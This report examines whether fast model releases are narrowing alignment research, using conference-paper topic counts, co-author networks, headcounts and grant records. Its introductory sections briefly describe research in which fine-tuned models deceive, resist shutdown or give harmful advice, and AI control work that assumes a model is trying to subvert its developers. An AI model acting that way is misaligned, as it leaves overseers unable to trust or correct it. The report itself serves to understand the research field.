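# Is Rapid Iteration Narrowing the Range of Approaches in Alignment Research?

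## What alignment research is and how narrowing can be measured

Alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend and avoid large unintended harm. It exists because current systems are neural networks that learn from examples and rewards, rather than programs whose behaviour developers write line by line. A network can therefore score well in training while learning something its developers did not want. A mild case is a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings. The more serious concern is that future systems may pursue unwanted goals too skilfully for people to check.

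Researchers disagree about whether and why alignment research has narrowed, partly because they disagree about what to count. Some think fast model releases, shared benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models or methods) and company incentives have concentrated the field on a few approaches. Others think it has become more varied, or that it has converged for good reasons. An approach here means a line of research with its own methods and its own account of how it would make AI safe.

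### The main approaches

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, sorts about 800 links under dozens of headings. Seven broad families are enough for an introduction.

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a close variant. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the model to give answers that the second network scores highly. The variants replace some of the human ratings with written principles or with ratings by another AI.

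Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge without help. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who is either a human or a weaker AI. The theory is that the judge can follow an argument about a problem too hard for the judge to solve alone.

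Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Safeguards are defences that developers put around a finished model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that check its output. In a related programme called AI control, researchers work from the assumption that the model is already trying to subvert its developers, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

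A "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. In recent work on "emergent misalignment", for example, researchers fine-tune a language model on one narrow antisocial task and find that it also deceives, resists shutdown or gives harmful advice, although they didn't train it to do any of these things.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, independent of any current AI design. A typical problem is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Safety by design tries to build systems whose structure makes them safe, for instance by writing a formal specification and proving that a program meets it. Most other approaches train a network first and correct it afterwards.

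Apart from agent foundations and much of safety by design, all of this is prosaic alignment, which means work on existing kinds of neural network without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The field's shift from theory towards real models is one of the changes people mean by narrowing.

### How fast the models change

Rapid iteration is the practice of releasing, testing and replacing models every few months, and fitting research to that schedule. Anthropic and Google document their own releases well. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which go back to May 2024, and the separate *Release notes* (2026) for its apps date the Claude models, and Google's developer changelog (2026) dates the Gemini models. The OpenAI dates come from third parties: Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, for GPT-4; 9to5Mac for GPT-5; Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the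 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, for GPT-6 Astra; and the software register endoflife.date (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 13 December 2023 | Google | Gemini Pro |
| 9 April 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview) |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
| 11 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) |
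| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 13 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
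| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The list leaves out many intermediate models, so releases within a single product line show the pace better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and seven successors by 22 September 2026, about one every ten weeks. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Its releases between those last two included GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6.

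Companies also withdraw old models. Google shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, less than four months after launching it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, although researchers can still apply for access. A study that takes a year may therefore describe a model that its readers can no longer use.

However, release dates reflect commercial schedules. Companies choose their own version numbers, and the time between two versions does not indicate how much the model changed, let alone how quickly the people studying it had to work.

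### Three questions and several rival causes

Whether rapid iteration is narrowing alignment research involves three questions: whether the range of approaches has narrowed, whether rapid iteration caused the narrowing, and whether the result is harmful. Each needs a separate answer. The range could have narrowed for reasons unrelated to speed. Rapid iteration could have narrowed it beneficially, if quick tests eliminated bad ideas. The field could also be dangerously uniform without having narrowed, if its range was never wide enough.

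Cause is the hardest of these to establish, because several other things changed in the same years. Language models became the most capable AI systems available, which made methods that apply to them more useful than many methods designed for other kinds of system. This would have happened even with one release every five years. The field also grew, and newcomers may choose areas with open models to experiment on and supervisors to learn from, whatever the release schedule.

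Shared funders are another possible cause of narrowing. Arb Research's review lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for the review, as a funder of many of the approaches it covers. If a few grantmakers have similar tastes, the work they fund will look similar too.

Finally, research may become concentrated because some approaches work better than others. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts, and said it was giving them lower priority. In a healthy science, one would hope to see this kind of concentration after failed experiments.

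Showing that speed is responsible for narrowing therefore requires evidence that these other explanations don't also predict. A record of a company team dropping a promising slow project to meet a launch date would count. So would a comparison of groups with the same funders and the same models, if those without a release schedule kept a wider range of approaches than those with one. A chart showing theoretical work declining while releases accelerate fits all the explanations equally well.

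### Shares, absolute numbers and distance

Narrowing means a fall in the range of approaches pursued. It can be measured in three ways: by each approach's share of the field, by the number of people working on each approach or papers about it, and by how much the approaches differ from one another.

Shares need a summary figure. A plain count of approaches will not do, since a field with 98 people on one approach and one each on two others would count as three. The effective number of approaches deals with this by weighting each approach by its size:

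N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here k is the number of approaches and each p is one approach's share of the field, written as a fraction. If three approaches have shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and 1 divided by 0.54 is about 1.9. Three equal shares give exactly 3. The sum of squares is also the chance that two researchers picked at random (with the same person allowed twice) work on the same approach. That chance is 54 per cent with the unequal shares and 33 per cent with equal ones.

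Shares can mislead when a field is growing. Suppose the lopsided field has 100 researchers, divided 70, 20 and 10 among three approaches, and grows to 1,000, divided 850, 100 and 50. The smallest approach now has five times as many people, but its share has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent, and the effective number of approaches has dropped from 1.9 to about 1.4. A measure based on shares would show narrowing even though every approach has gained researchers.

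Which of them is right depends on the harm they have in mind. The larger field is better off if an approach needs a minimum number of people to make progress, but each approach's share of the field matters more if the worry is that developers will adopt whatever most experts know.

The choice of categories can change the result even more. Dividing the dominant approach among the original 100 researchers into seven specialities of ten people each raises the effective number from 1.9 to 8.3, even though nobody's work has changed.

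Surveys of alignment research have to choose how finely to divide the field. Under black-box safety, meaning work on a model's behaviour without examining its internals, Arb Research has separate entries for unlearning, control, safeguards and chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), among others. A coarser scheme could call all of them "testing and controlling language models". A paper can also fit more than one category. Arb Research lists *Subliminal Learning*, on language models passing on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data, under both emergent misalignment and "model psychopathology". Any comparison over time therefore needs one fixed set of categories, and ideally a second set to check whether the same trend appears.

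Measures of distance are meant to avoid this problem. Ecologists have the same problem with closely related species, and one remedy is to weight each pair of categories by how similar they are, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Three equally common approaches with nothing in common have an effective number of 3. If each pair is 0.8 similar, the effective number falls to about 1.15.

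Similarity between approaches is hard to define. AI control and iterative alignment, Arb Research's name for the family that includes RLHF, both involve experiments on the same language models, so they look similar when compared by their tools. But their assumptions are nearly opposite. Control assumes that the model is working against its developers, while iterative alignment, according to Arb Research, has to assume that deception is hard for a model and that "relevant capabilities are harder than alignment". Assumptions are probably the better guide to correlated failure, where several safety methods fail under the same conditions, because a false assumption causes every method that depends on it to fail. Shared tools can also be a common weakness if they all stop working on some new kind of AI system.

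### What counts as "alignment"

All of these measures require agreement on which work belongs to the field, but researchers do not agree. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue in *Position* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers use "AI alignment" for at least three ideals, which differ in what should be aligned and what it should be aligned to.

Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, so correcting a model's factual errors is alignment work. "Social judiciousness" concerns AI as people actually use it, and a system fails if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends, such as discrimination or polarisation. "Takeover avoidance" concerns the aims of future, highly capable systems, which might pursue outcomes that people do not want and hide this until nobody can stop them.

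Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the ideals can conflict. Improving a model's factual accuracy makes it more reliable at tasks and may reduce the spread of misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes a scheming model more competent. Similarly, training a model to write inoffensive reasoning improves what users see but may teach the model to hide its intentions. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished succeeds by one standard but fails by another if it causes addiction.

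Jha and colleagues partly accept the objection that such conflicts are rare and that most good work helps on every count. Filtering harmful material out of training data, for example, can serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of useful abilities. They don't estimate how often the ideals conflict, and they leave open how far reducing errors strengthens the abilities a model would need for scheming. Their case for real conflict is therefore plausible but unmeasured, and much weaker than their case that the word has several meanings, which is the one that matters for counting approaches.

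The effective number of approaches depends on which papers count as alignment research. Suppose the lopsided field has 100 papers, with 70 on RLHF and its relatives and 20 and 10 on the other two approaches, and that 60 of the 70 aim only at more helpful answers. Someone who counts task reliability as alignment includes all 100 papers and gets an effective number of 1.9. Someone who counts only takeover avoidance excludes those 60, which leaves 10, 20 and 10 papers, and gets 2.7.

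The meaning of "alignment" has also changed. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in work on highly advanced future systems. By 2022, when OpenAI's researchers introduced InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, they were using the word for the problem of language models giving untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers. A search for "alignment" in paper titles over that period would pick up this change in vocabulary along with any change in research, so it could make RLHF seem to have taken over the field even if work on every older approach had continued as before.

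A definition by purpose, such as the one Arb Research uses for AI safety ("technical work intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects"), avoids some of this but requires judging what each paper is for. It also doesn't help with work that never becomes a paper. Arb Research tries to include early-stage ideas but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that can already be written up as a paper. Counts of published output therefore over-represent approaches that yield results quickly, which are the same approaches rapid iteration would be expected to favour.

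## What published papers show about the mix of topics

Conference papers are the easiest part of the field to count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the most detailed count, sorting 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, seven on machine learning or natural language processing and three on AI ethics.

Silva and Oduro studied how AI safety research treats anti-Blackness, the subjugation of Black people, and they argue that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves this harm out. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mention race in the abstract and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Their analysis required them to assign a topic to every safety paper. They did not test whether alignment research had narrowed, but those topic labels are the part of their study relevant to that question.

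The study defines safety narrowly. A paper counts if its main focus is aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk. Interpretability papers count if they give general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if they study toy models. The study uses this definition because AI companies use it in the policies that determine which risks require action. Papers on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, go into a separate ethics class. Papers on making narrower models robust or explainable go into a reliability class, and the rest are classed as general machine learning.

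A language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek first read each title and abstract and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, with instructions to keep a paper when unsure. A second DeepSeek model then scored how central safety was to each paper, discarded those that mentioned it only in passing, and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 a main topic from a list of 19.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro reran samples through Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage in 98 per cent of cases, and on which of seven topic groups it belonged to in 85 per cent. For the topic groups, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83. Agreement was weakest on how central safety was to a paper, with a kappa of 0.46. One of the two researchers judged 131 disagreements by hand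 and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so errors that the models share would have gone unnoticed. The labels are good enough to detect large shifts between topic groups, but differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

### Three large topics and many small ones

Silva and Oduro found that the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the papers the conferences accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. About 85 per cent of the six-year total appeared in 2024 and 2025, so the totals below mostly describe those two years.

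| Topic group | Papers, 2020–2025 | Topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 779 | Interpretability 761, monitoring 18 |
| Robustness and defence | 549 | Red-teaming 422, adversarial robustness 127 |
| Capability control and unlearning | 398 | Alignment training 398 |
| Threat modelling and evaluations | 259 | Safeguards 124, harm and trustworthiness evaluations 91, scheming and deception 14, auditing 13, dangerous-capability evaluations 11, model organisms 3, control 2, biorisk 1 |
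| Scalable oversight and value learning | 132 | Scalable oversight 113, multi-agent safety 19 |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 37 | Agent foundations 37 |
| Technical governance and policy | 28 | Policy 21, strategy and forecasting 6, AI welfare 1 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training (which includes RLHF) make up 72 per cent of the papers. Ten of the 19 topics have fewer than 20 papers each and 88 in total. The effective number of approaches is 4.9, so the papers are about as concentrated as if they were divided equally among five topics. The number is 4.1 when calculated from the seven groups instead of the 19 topics.

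Interpretability's place in the safety class is debatable, since many people study how networks work out of curiosity or to improve them. Excluding its 761 papers doesn't change the result much, and gives an effective number of 5.2 for the remaining 18 topics.

There is no obvious standard for judging an effective number of 4.9. Silva and Oduro's ethics papers, which they divided into 20 topics, have an effective number of 7.3, so safety is more concentrated than ethics by this measure. But the two lists of topics come from different literatures, and the ethics list may simply be more finely divided.

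### Did the mix narrow between 2020 and 2025?

Silva and Oduro also give the shares of some groups at the start and end of the period. The paper counts here are calculated from those shares and the yearly totals.

| Topic groups | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, capability control and threat modelling, combined | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
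| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| Scalable oversight and governance, combined | 9% (3) | 7% (about 90) |

The largest group's share of papers fell from more than half in 2020 to less than a third in 2025, so by this measure the field spread out. The effective number also rose if all seven groups are counted separately. The combined rows hide the exact split between some groups, but the six-year totals limit how many papers any one group can have had in 2025. The effective number was therefore at most 2.8 in 2020 and at least about 3.1 in 2025. If the 2025 papers were divided in the same proportions as the six-year totals, it was about 4.2 that year.

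However, the four rows of the table as they stand give the opposite result, a fall from 2.6 to 2.1. The difference comes from the row that grew to 60 per cent. If red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards are distinct approaches, three groups are growing at once, but if they are all ways of attacking or constraining a finished language model, one approach is taking over. Silva and Oduro lean towards the second view when they describe a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them.

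The figures for agent foundations can also be read in two ways. Its share of safety papers fell by a factor of nearly 30, but the number of papers went from about six in the first year to about eight in the last. The six-year total was 37, which leaves about 23 papers for the four years in between, or roughly six a year. Output at these conferences was therefore roughly flat while the rest of safety research grew. The conferences themselves nearly tripled in size, so agent foundations fell from about nine in every 10,000 accepted papers to about four.

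Both readings are true. These numbers don't support the concern that theorists gave up or lost their jobs, but they are consistent with the concern that the people and money entering the field went almost entirely to other work. Agent foundations accounted for one in six safety papers at conferences in 2020 and one in 160 in 2025.

The 2020 baseline is weak, though, because it rests on only 34 papers. Each paper accounts for about three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. If we treat the 34 as a random draw from the work that might have appeared that year, the 95 per cent range is 8 to 34 per cent for agent foundations and 40 to 71 per cent for interpretability and understanding. Both 2025 shares lie below these ranges, so the falls are probably real, but their size is very uncertain.

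The 2020 sample is also unrepresentative, which a margin of error doesn't account for. It contains 34 papers from ten conferences, but much of that year's alignment research appeared in online forums and company reports. A comparison starting in 2023, with 160 papers, would be more reliable, though it would miss any change before GPT-4.

Silva and Oduro connect the shift to the deployment of chat models, which gave researchers something to red-team and safeguard. That is plausible, but their yearly shares don't show how much of the shift came from the arrival of chatbots and how much from the speed at which companies replaced them.

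### Separate circles of co-authors

Topic counts also leave out who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration in AI safety and ethics. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from a set of 102,329 from twelve conferences. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers with more than one of the selected papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

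Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1 per cent, which is the share of co-author links that join two researchers from the same camp, either safety or ethics. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to camp, the share would be about 50 per cent, because the camps are of similar size. They tested the result by shuffling the camp labels at random and by rewiring the network, and chance did not explain it.

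The 83 per cent figure probably overstates the separation. Half of the 4,564 researchers are mixed, with both safety and ethics terms in their papers. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, which gives exactly 83.1 per cent overall if the researchers at both ends of every link are labelled either safety or ethics. The calculation seems to have either left out the mixed researchers, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or assigned them to one side.

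In the same study, only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent in a network with random labels. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0 per cent, so part of the distance between the camps comes from ethics researchers being thinly connected in general.

None of this measures narrowing directly. The network pools all six years, so it can't show a trend, and it covers safety research's links to other work rather than the number of approaches within it. It is still relevant because those links could bring in new methods. In Silva and Oduro's data, 10.5 per cent of ethics papers include studies of people and 4.9 per cent include audits, compared with 1.1 and 0.4 per cent of safety papers, but safety researchers seldom write with the people who know these methods best.

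### What a broader definition changes

The two teams drew on many of the same conferences but disagree widely about which papers are safety research. Roytburg and Miller's keywords include "distributional shift", "explainability" and "formal verification", and their instructions to the language model describe safety as making advanced systems robust, reliable and faithful to what people intend. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two datasets. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage classed only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics. The teams agreed much more on ethics, where 81 per cent of the matched papers kept their label.

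Older surveys define safety even more broadly. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, some 2 per cent of all AI research, and that annual output grew by 315 per cent. The clusters it highlighted were data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data). Under Silva and Oduro's rules, fairness and gender bias would mostly count as ethics, and explainability and out-of-distribution detection mostly as reliability, so hardly any of the highlighted work would count as safety.

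Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a similar result by reading instead of counting. They searched two large databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added some influential preprints, and kept 383 papers after a full reading. The search ended in November 2023. When they sorted the papers by the risk addressed, the largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour by the AI itself, which included corrigibility (whether an agent accepts correction) and the mathematics of rational agents. They conclude that safety research has long been varied and continuous with ordinary engineering, and that the recent focus on existential risk obscures this.

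A broad definition therefore makes the field look older, larger and more varied. Calculated from Silva and Oduro's tables, the effective number of topics rises from 4.9 to about 12 if their safety and ethics papers count as one field with 39 topics. The trend changes too. The combined field had 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers in 2020, but was almost evenly balanced by 2025, with 1,213 and 1,282. Growth also looks slower. Roytburg and Miller's yearly total for safety and ethics rose less than fourfold, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, while Silva and Oduro's narrow safety class grew seventeenfold over the same years.

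The narrower definition is better for judging whether alignment research has narrowed in the sense most critics mean. Research on blurry photographs, for example, does not address the worry that the field has too few ideas for controlling a deceptive AI. But the breadth of the older literature is evidence against the stronger claim that published safety work as a whole has shrunk to a few methods for testing chatbots. The data from ETO and from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stop in 2022 and 2023, so they cannot show what happened to that wider literature afterwards.

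### What conference papers leave out

AI control has its own entry in Arb Research's review of the field, yet Silva and Oduro found only two papers on it in six years. They found three on model organisms, 14 on scheming and deception and 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations. The near-absence of catastrophic risks from the published literature at least partly reflects where people publish, though Silva and Oduro present it as a finding about the field's priorities.

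Silva and Oduro included only papers from the conferences' main tracks. They left out workshops, where researchers often present early results, as well as journals, preprints and industry reports. They also left out the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so the study probably undercounts work on evaluation. The totals count each paper under one main topic, so a control paper about monitoring could be counted under monitoring rather than control. Because the models read only titles and abstracts, they would miss a safety motive that appears only in the body of a paper.

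The omission of forum posts is a larger gap for theory. Much agent foundations work appears on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers publish and criticise arguments without formal peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call them central platforms for some communities and say that a complete survey would have to analyse their content. Without that analysis, the flat count of six papers a year doesn't show whether theory on the forums is growing or shrinking. Nor does it separate theorists who left the field from those who stopped submitting to conferences but kept posting online.

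Unpublished work is even harder to account for. A company may never publish its internal safety research, and failed experiments rarely become papers anywhere. If several groups try an approach and drop it without publishing, the low paper count reflects a judgement that outsiders can't inspect, and they may assume the approach was neglected.

The conference figures leave out forums, which makes theory look smaller than it is, but they also leave out company reports, which contain a good deal of work on current language models. The figures are best read as evidence about peer-reviewed machine-learning research, where newcomers from universities are most likely to look for problems and career rewards.

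### Counting papers in 2026

Preprints could fill some of these gaps, because they appear faster and include work that no conference has accepted. But the numbers from arXiv, the server where most AI preprints go, have recently become much harder to interpret. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes the growth to AI tools, which it says have removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. It announced, as a stopgap, that each person could submit no more than two new papers a month from 1 October 2026.

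Submissions to arXiv's main AI category rose more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, while submissions overall doubled. Wen Le (2026), reporting for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, wrote that arXiv complained about thin papers of narrow scope and about "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several.

This makes the number of papers an unreliable measure of effort. Six times as many papers no longer implies anything close to six times as many researchers or ideas. The inflation is also unlikely to be equal across approaches. An AI agent can run a slightly different attack on a slightly different chatbot and write up the result in a day, and such a study is easy to split into several papers. Topics that suit this kind of study could therefore take up a larger share of papers even if researchers' interests stayed the same.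 Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in alignment research.

The cap adds its own distortions. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can have their members take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October. Rejected papers also count toward the cap, which may make authors less willing to submit unusual work.

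An earlier rule affects theory and argument more directly. In autumn 2025 arXiv began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the rule did not affect ordinary research papers. The rule alone could therefore cause a drop in conceptual alignment papers on arXiv after that date. These problems largely do not affect Silva and Oduro's conference data, which end in 2025, but they would affect an update that used preprints to cover 2026. Counting distinct authors would help, since AI tools can multiply one person's output without adding anyone to the field.

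## Where the researchers and the grants are

AI tools can increase the number of papers more easily than the number of researchers. The most detailed public headcount is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). McAleese listed known organisations doing technical safety research and gave each one a founding year, a single category and an estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person working full time). The analysis found 67 active organisations with an estimated 604 FTEs in total. A fitted curve put annual growth at 21 per cent for FTEs and 24 per cent for organisations. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical FTEs, so the field roughly doubled in three years.

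The totals below add up the active rows in each category. The table has 66 active rows, one fewer than the headline figure, probably because McAleese deleted a duplicate that a reader had spotted.

| Category | Active organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 14 | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 |
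| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Seven other categories with one organisation each | 7 | 20 |

The effective number of approaches across all 17 categories is 5.3, close to the 4.9 for conference papers. But the "miscellaneous" category combines groups that work on several things at once with work on scalable oversight and robustness to attack, so it isn't a single approach. The effective number would rise to 9.9 if each of the category's 15 organisations had its own approach, and fall below 5 if most of their staff were doing interpretability or testing language models.

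Giving each organisation a single label distorts other counts too. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including ones for control, alignment evaluations and the model's character. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for half of the evaluations total, but its staff also work on debate and on mathematical guarantees. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, is counted as one person working on provably safe AI, because the teams it pays are employed elsewhere.

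The estimates are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post's comments call "an intuitive guess". The figures for the large companies are low, at 15 FTEs for OpenAI and 30 for Google DeepMind. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese counted only full-time safety teams and accepted that this could miss many people who work on safety some of the time. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and inferred that the present total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

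A simpler explanation for part of that revision is that the new model uses each organisation's current size for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates headcounts for the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. The model also can't show how the mix of approaches changed inside existing organisations.

### A larger count, and the smallest agendas

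Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, nearly as many as McAleese found in the whole field. The category covers work that improves a model by adjusting its output, and most of these people are on companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw text predictor into a usable product. Besides RLHF, the category includes using existing models to supervise new ones, steering a model's internal activity while it runs, and "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not learn to misbehave more generally.

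McAleese lists a total of 90 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so that count must leave out most of these 500. If work on task reliability is alignment, the 500 belong in the count, and iterative alignment is by far the largest approach. Few of them belong if alignment means only avoiding takeover.

The two counts can't be added together because some people appear in both and the counts use different criteria for whom to include. Arb Research's own entries can't be added up either because, according to its *Methodology* page, people and work can appear under several of its roughly 70 agendas. The 14 interpretability entries sum to between 384 and 934 FTEs, or three to eight times McAleese's total for the same subject, and one Google DeepMind researcher, Neel Nanda, is named under five of them. The ranges are also wide, with an estimate of 5 to 50 for AI control.

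The counts are more useful for the smallest agendas, since double counting can only make an agenda look bigger. Arb Research counts three FTEs on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it would mean for them to be aligned. Research on human inductive biases, which looks for links between how people and neural networks learn, has four. Brain-like AGI safety, which tries to find the brain circuits behind social instincts and adapt them for AI, has between one and five.

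Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations proper, but its eight other theoretical agendas together have between 14 and 73 FTEs, even with double-counting. Red-teaming, safeguards and tests of model capabilities each have more than 100. McAleese used quite different methods and found eight people in agent foundations and four at the Alignment Research Center, the only group labelled as theoretical research. The two estimates differ on almost everything else, so their agreement that very few people work on theory deserves some weight.

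A small headcount doesn't prove neglect. When a commenter compared the field with work on climate change, McAleese replied that it could also be compared with the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people, or with the law of universal gravitation, which one person discovered.

### Do new organisations bring new approaches?

A dataset posted on LessWrong in July 2026 is meant to supply the history that the headcounts lack. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including foundings, publications, grants and closures, with a year, actor, research direction, source and confidence rating for each. Its compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much somebody recorded rather than how much happened. The entries for recent years came from a thorough search of primary sources, while those for early years came largely from retrospectives. Arb Research has the same problem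 with its review, which grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. The reason given on the *Methodology* page is "We looked harder and the field has grown."

The dataset shows a record 24 organisations founded in 2024 and seven in 2025. Its compiler presents this as proliferation, even though money and attention were concentrating in a few organisations. But the dataset's entries for the new organisations came from a field-growth analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently McAleese's, so the figure is not independent of that analysis. McAleese dates 15 technical organisations and 11 policy or advocacy ones to 2024. A list made in 2025 will also tend to include young groups that may soon fold, while missing similar groups that started in 2018 and disappeared.

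Thirteen of the 15 technical newcomers work in three areas: six on interpretability, four on language-model safety and three on AI security. The other two, in control and provably safe AI, have one FTE each. Interpretability has 57 of the group's 83 FTEs, and the effective number of approaches is 1.9. The five organisations that started in 2025 each have a different label, but together they have only 24 FTEs.

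These labels hide some differences. The six interpretability groups include Transluce, which Arb Research lists under AI tools that explain other AIs, and Simplex, which it lists under the geometry of a network's internal representations. A finer classification would separate them, though both assume that people can learn enough from a network's internals to make it safer.

McAleese's table also allows a rough comparison between the end of 2023 and 2025. Removing the organisations that began after 2023 and restoring the three that closed in 2024 gives an effective number of 4.8, against 5.3 in 2025. Without the miscellaneous category, the figures are 5.3 and 5.1. As far as these labels can show, openings and closures left the range of approaches about the same. The comparison assumes every organisation stayed the same size, so it cannot detect a company moving its staff from one approach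 to another.

Agent foundations is the exception. The category fell from 18 FTEs to eight when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has ten FTEs in the table, gave up technical research in 2024. It shrank in absolute numbers as well as in share, which the conference papers did not show.

### What the grant records can and cannot show

Funding also indicates which approaches the field supports. The LessWrong dataset itemises 79 grants worth about $764 million. Government bodies account for about $339 million (44 per cent), most of which dates from 2023 or later. Before then, philanthropists provided nearly all the funding. The largest public sources are the UK's AI Security Institute, at $159 million, and ARIA, at $74 million. Several of the government figures are announced budgets rather than money paid out, and Canada's covers five years.

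Greater variety among funders did not obviously widen the range of research. The dataset attributes about $97 million to evaluations, almost all of it from 2024 and 2025. About $66 million of that is funding for AI safety bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The compiler counted the whole amount as evaluations, which is the same flaw as McAleese's single label. The money may have supported a wider range of work, but the records aren't detailed enough to tell.

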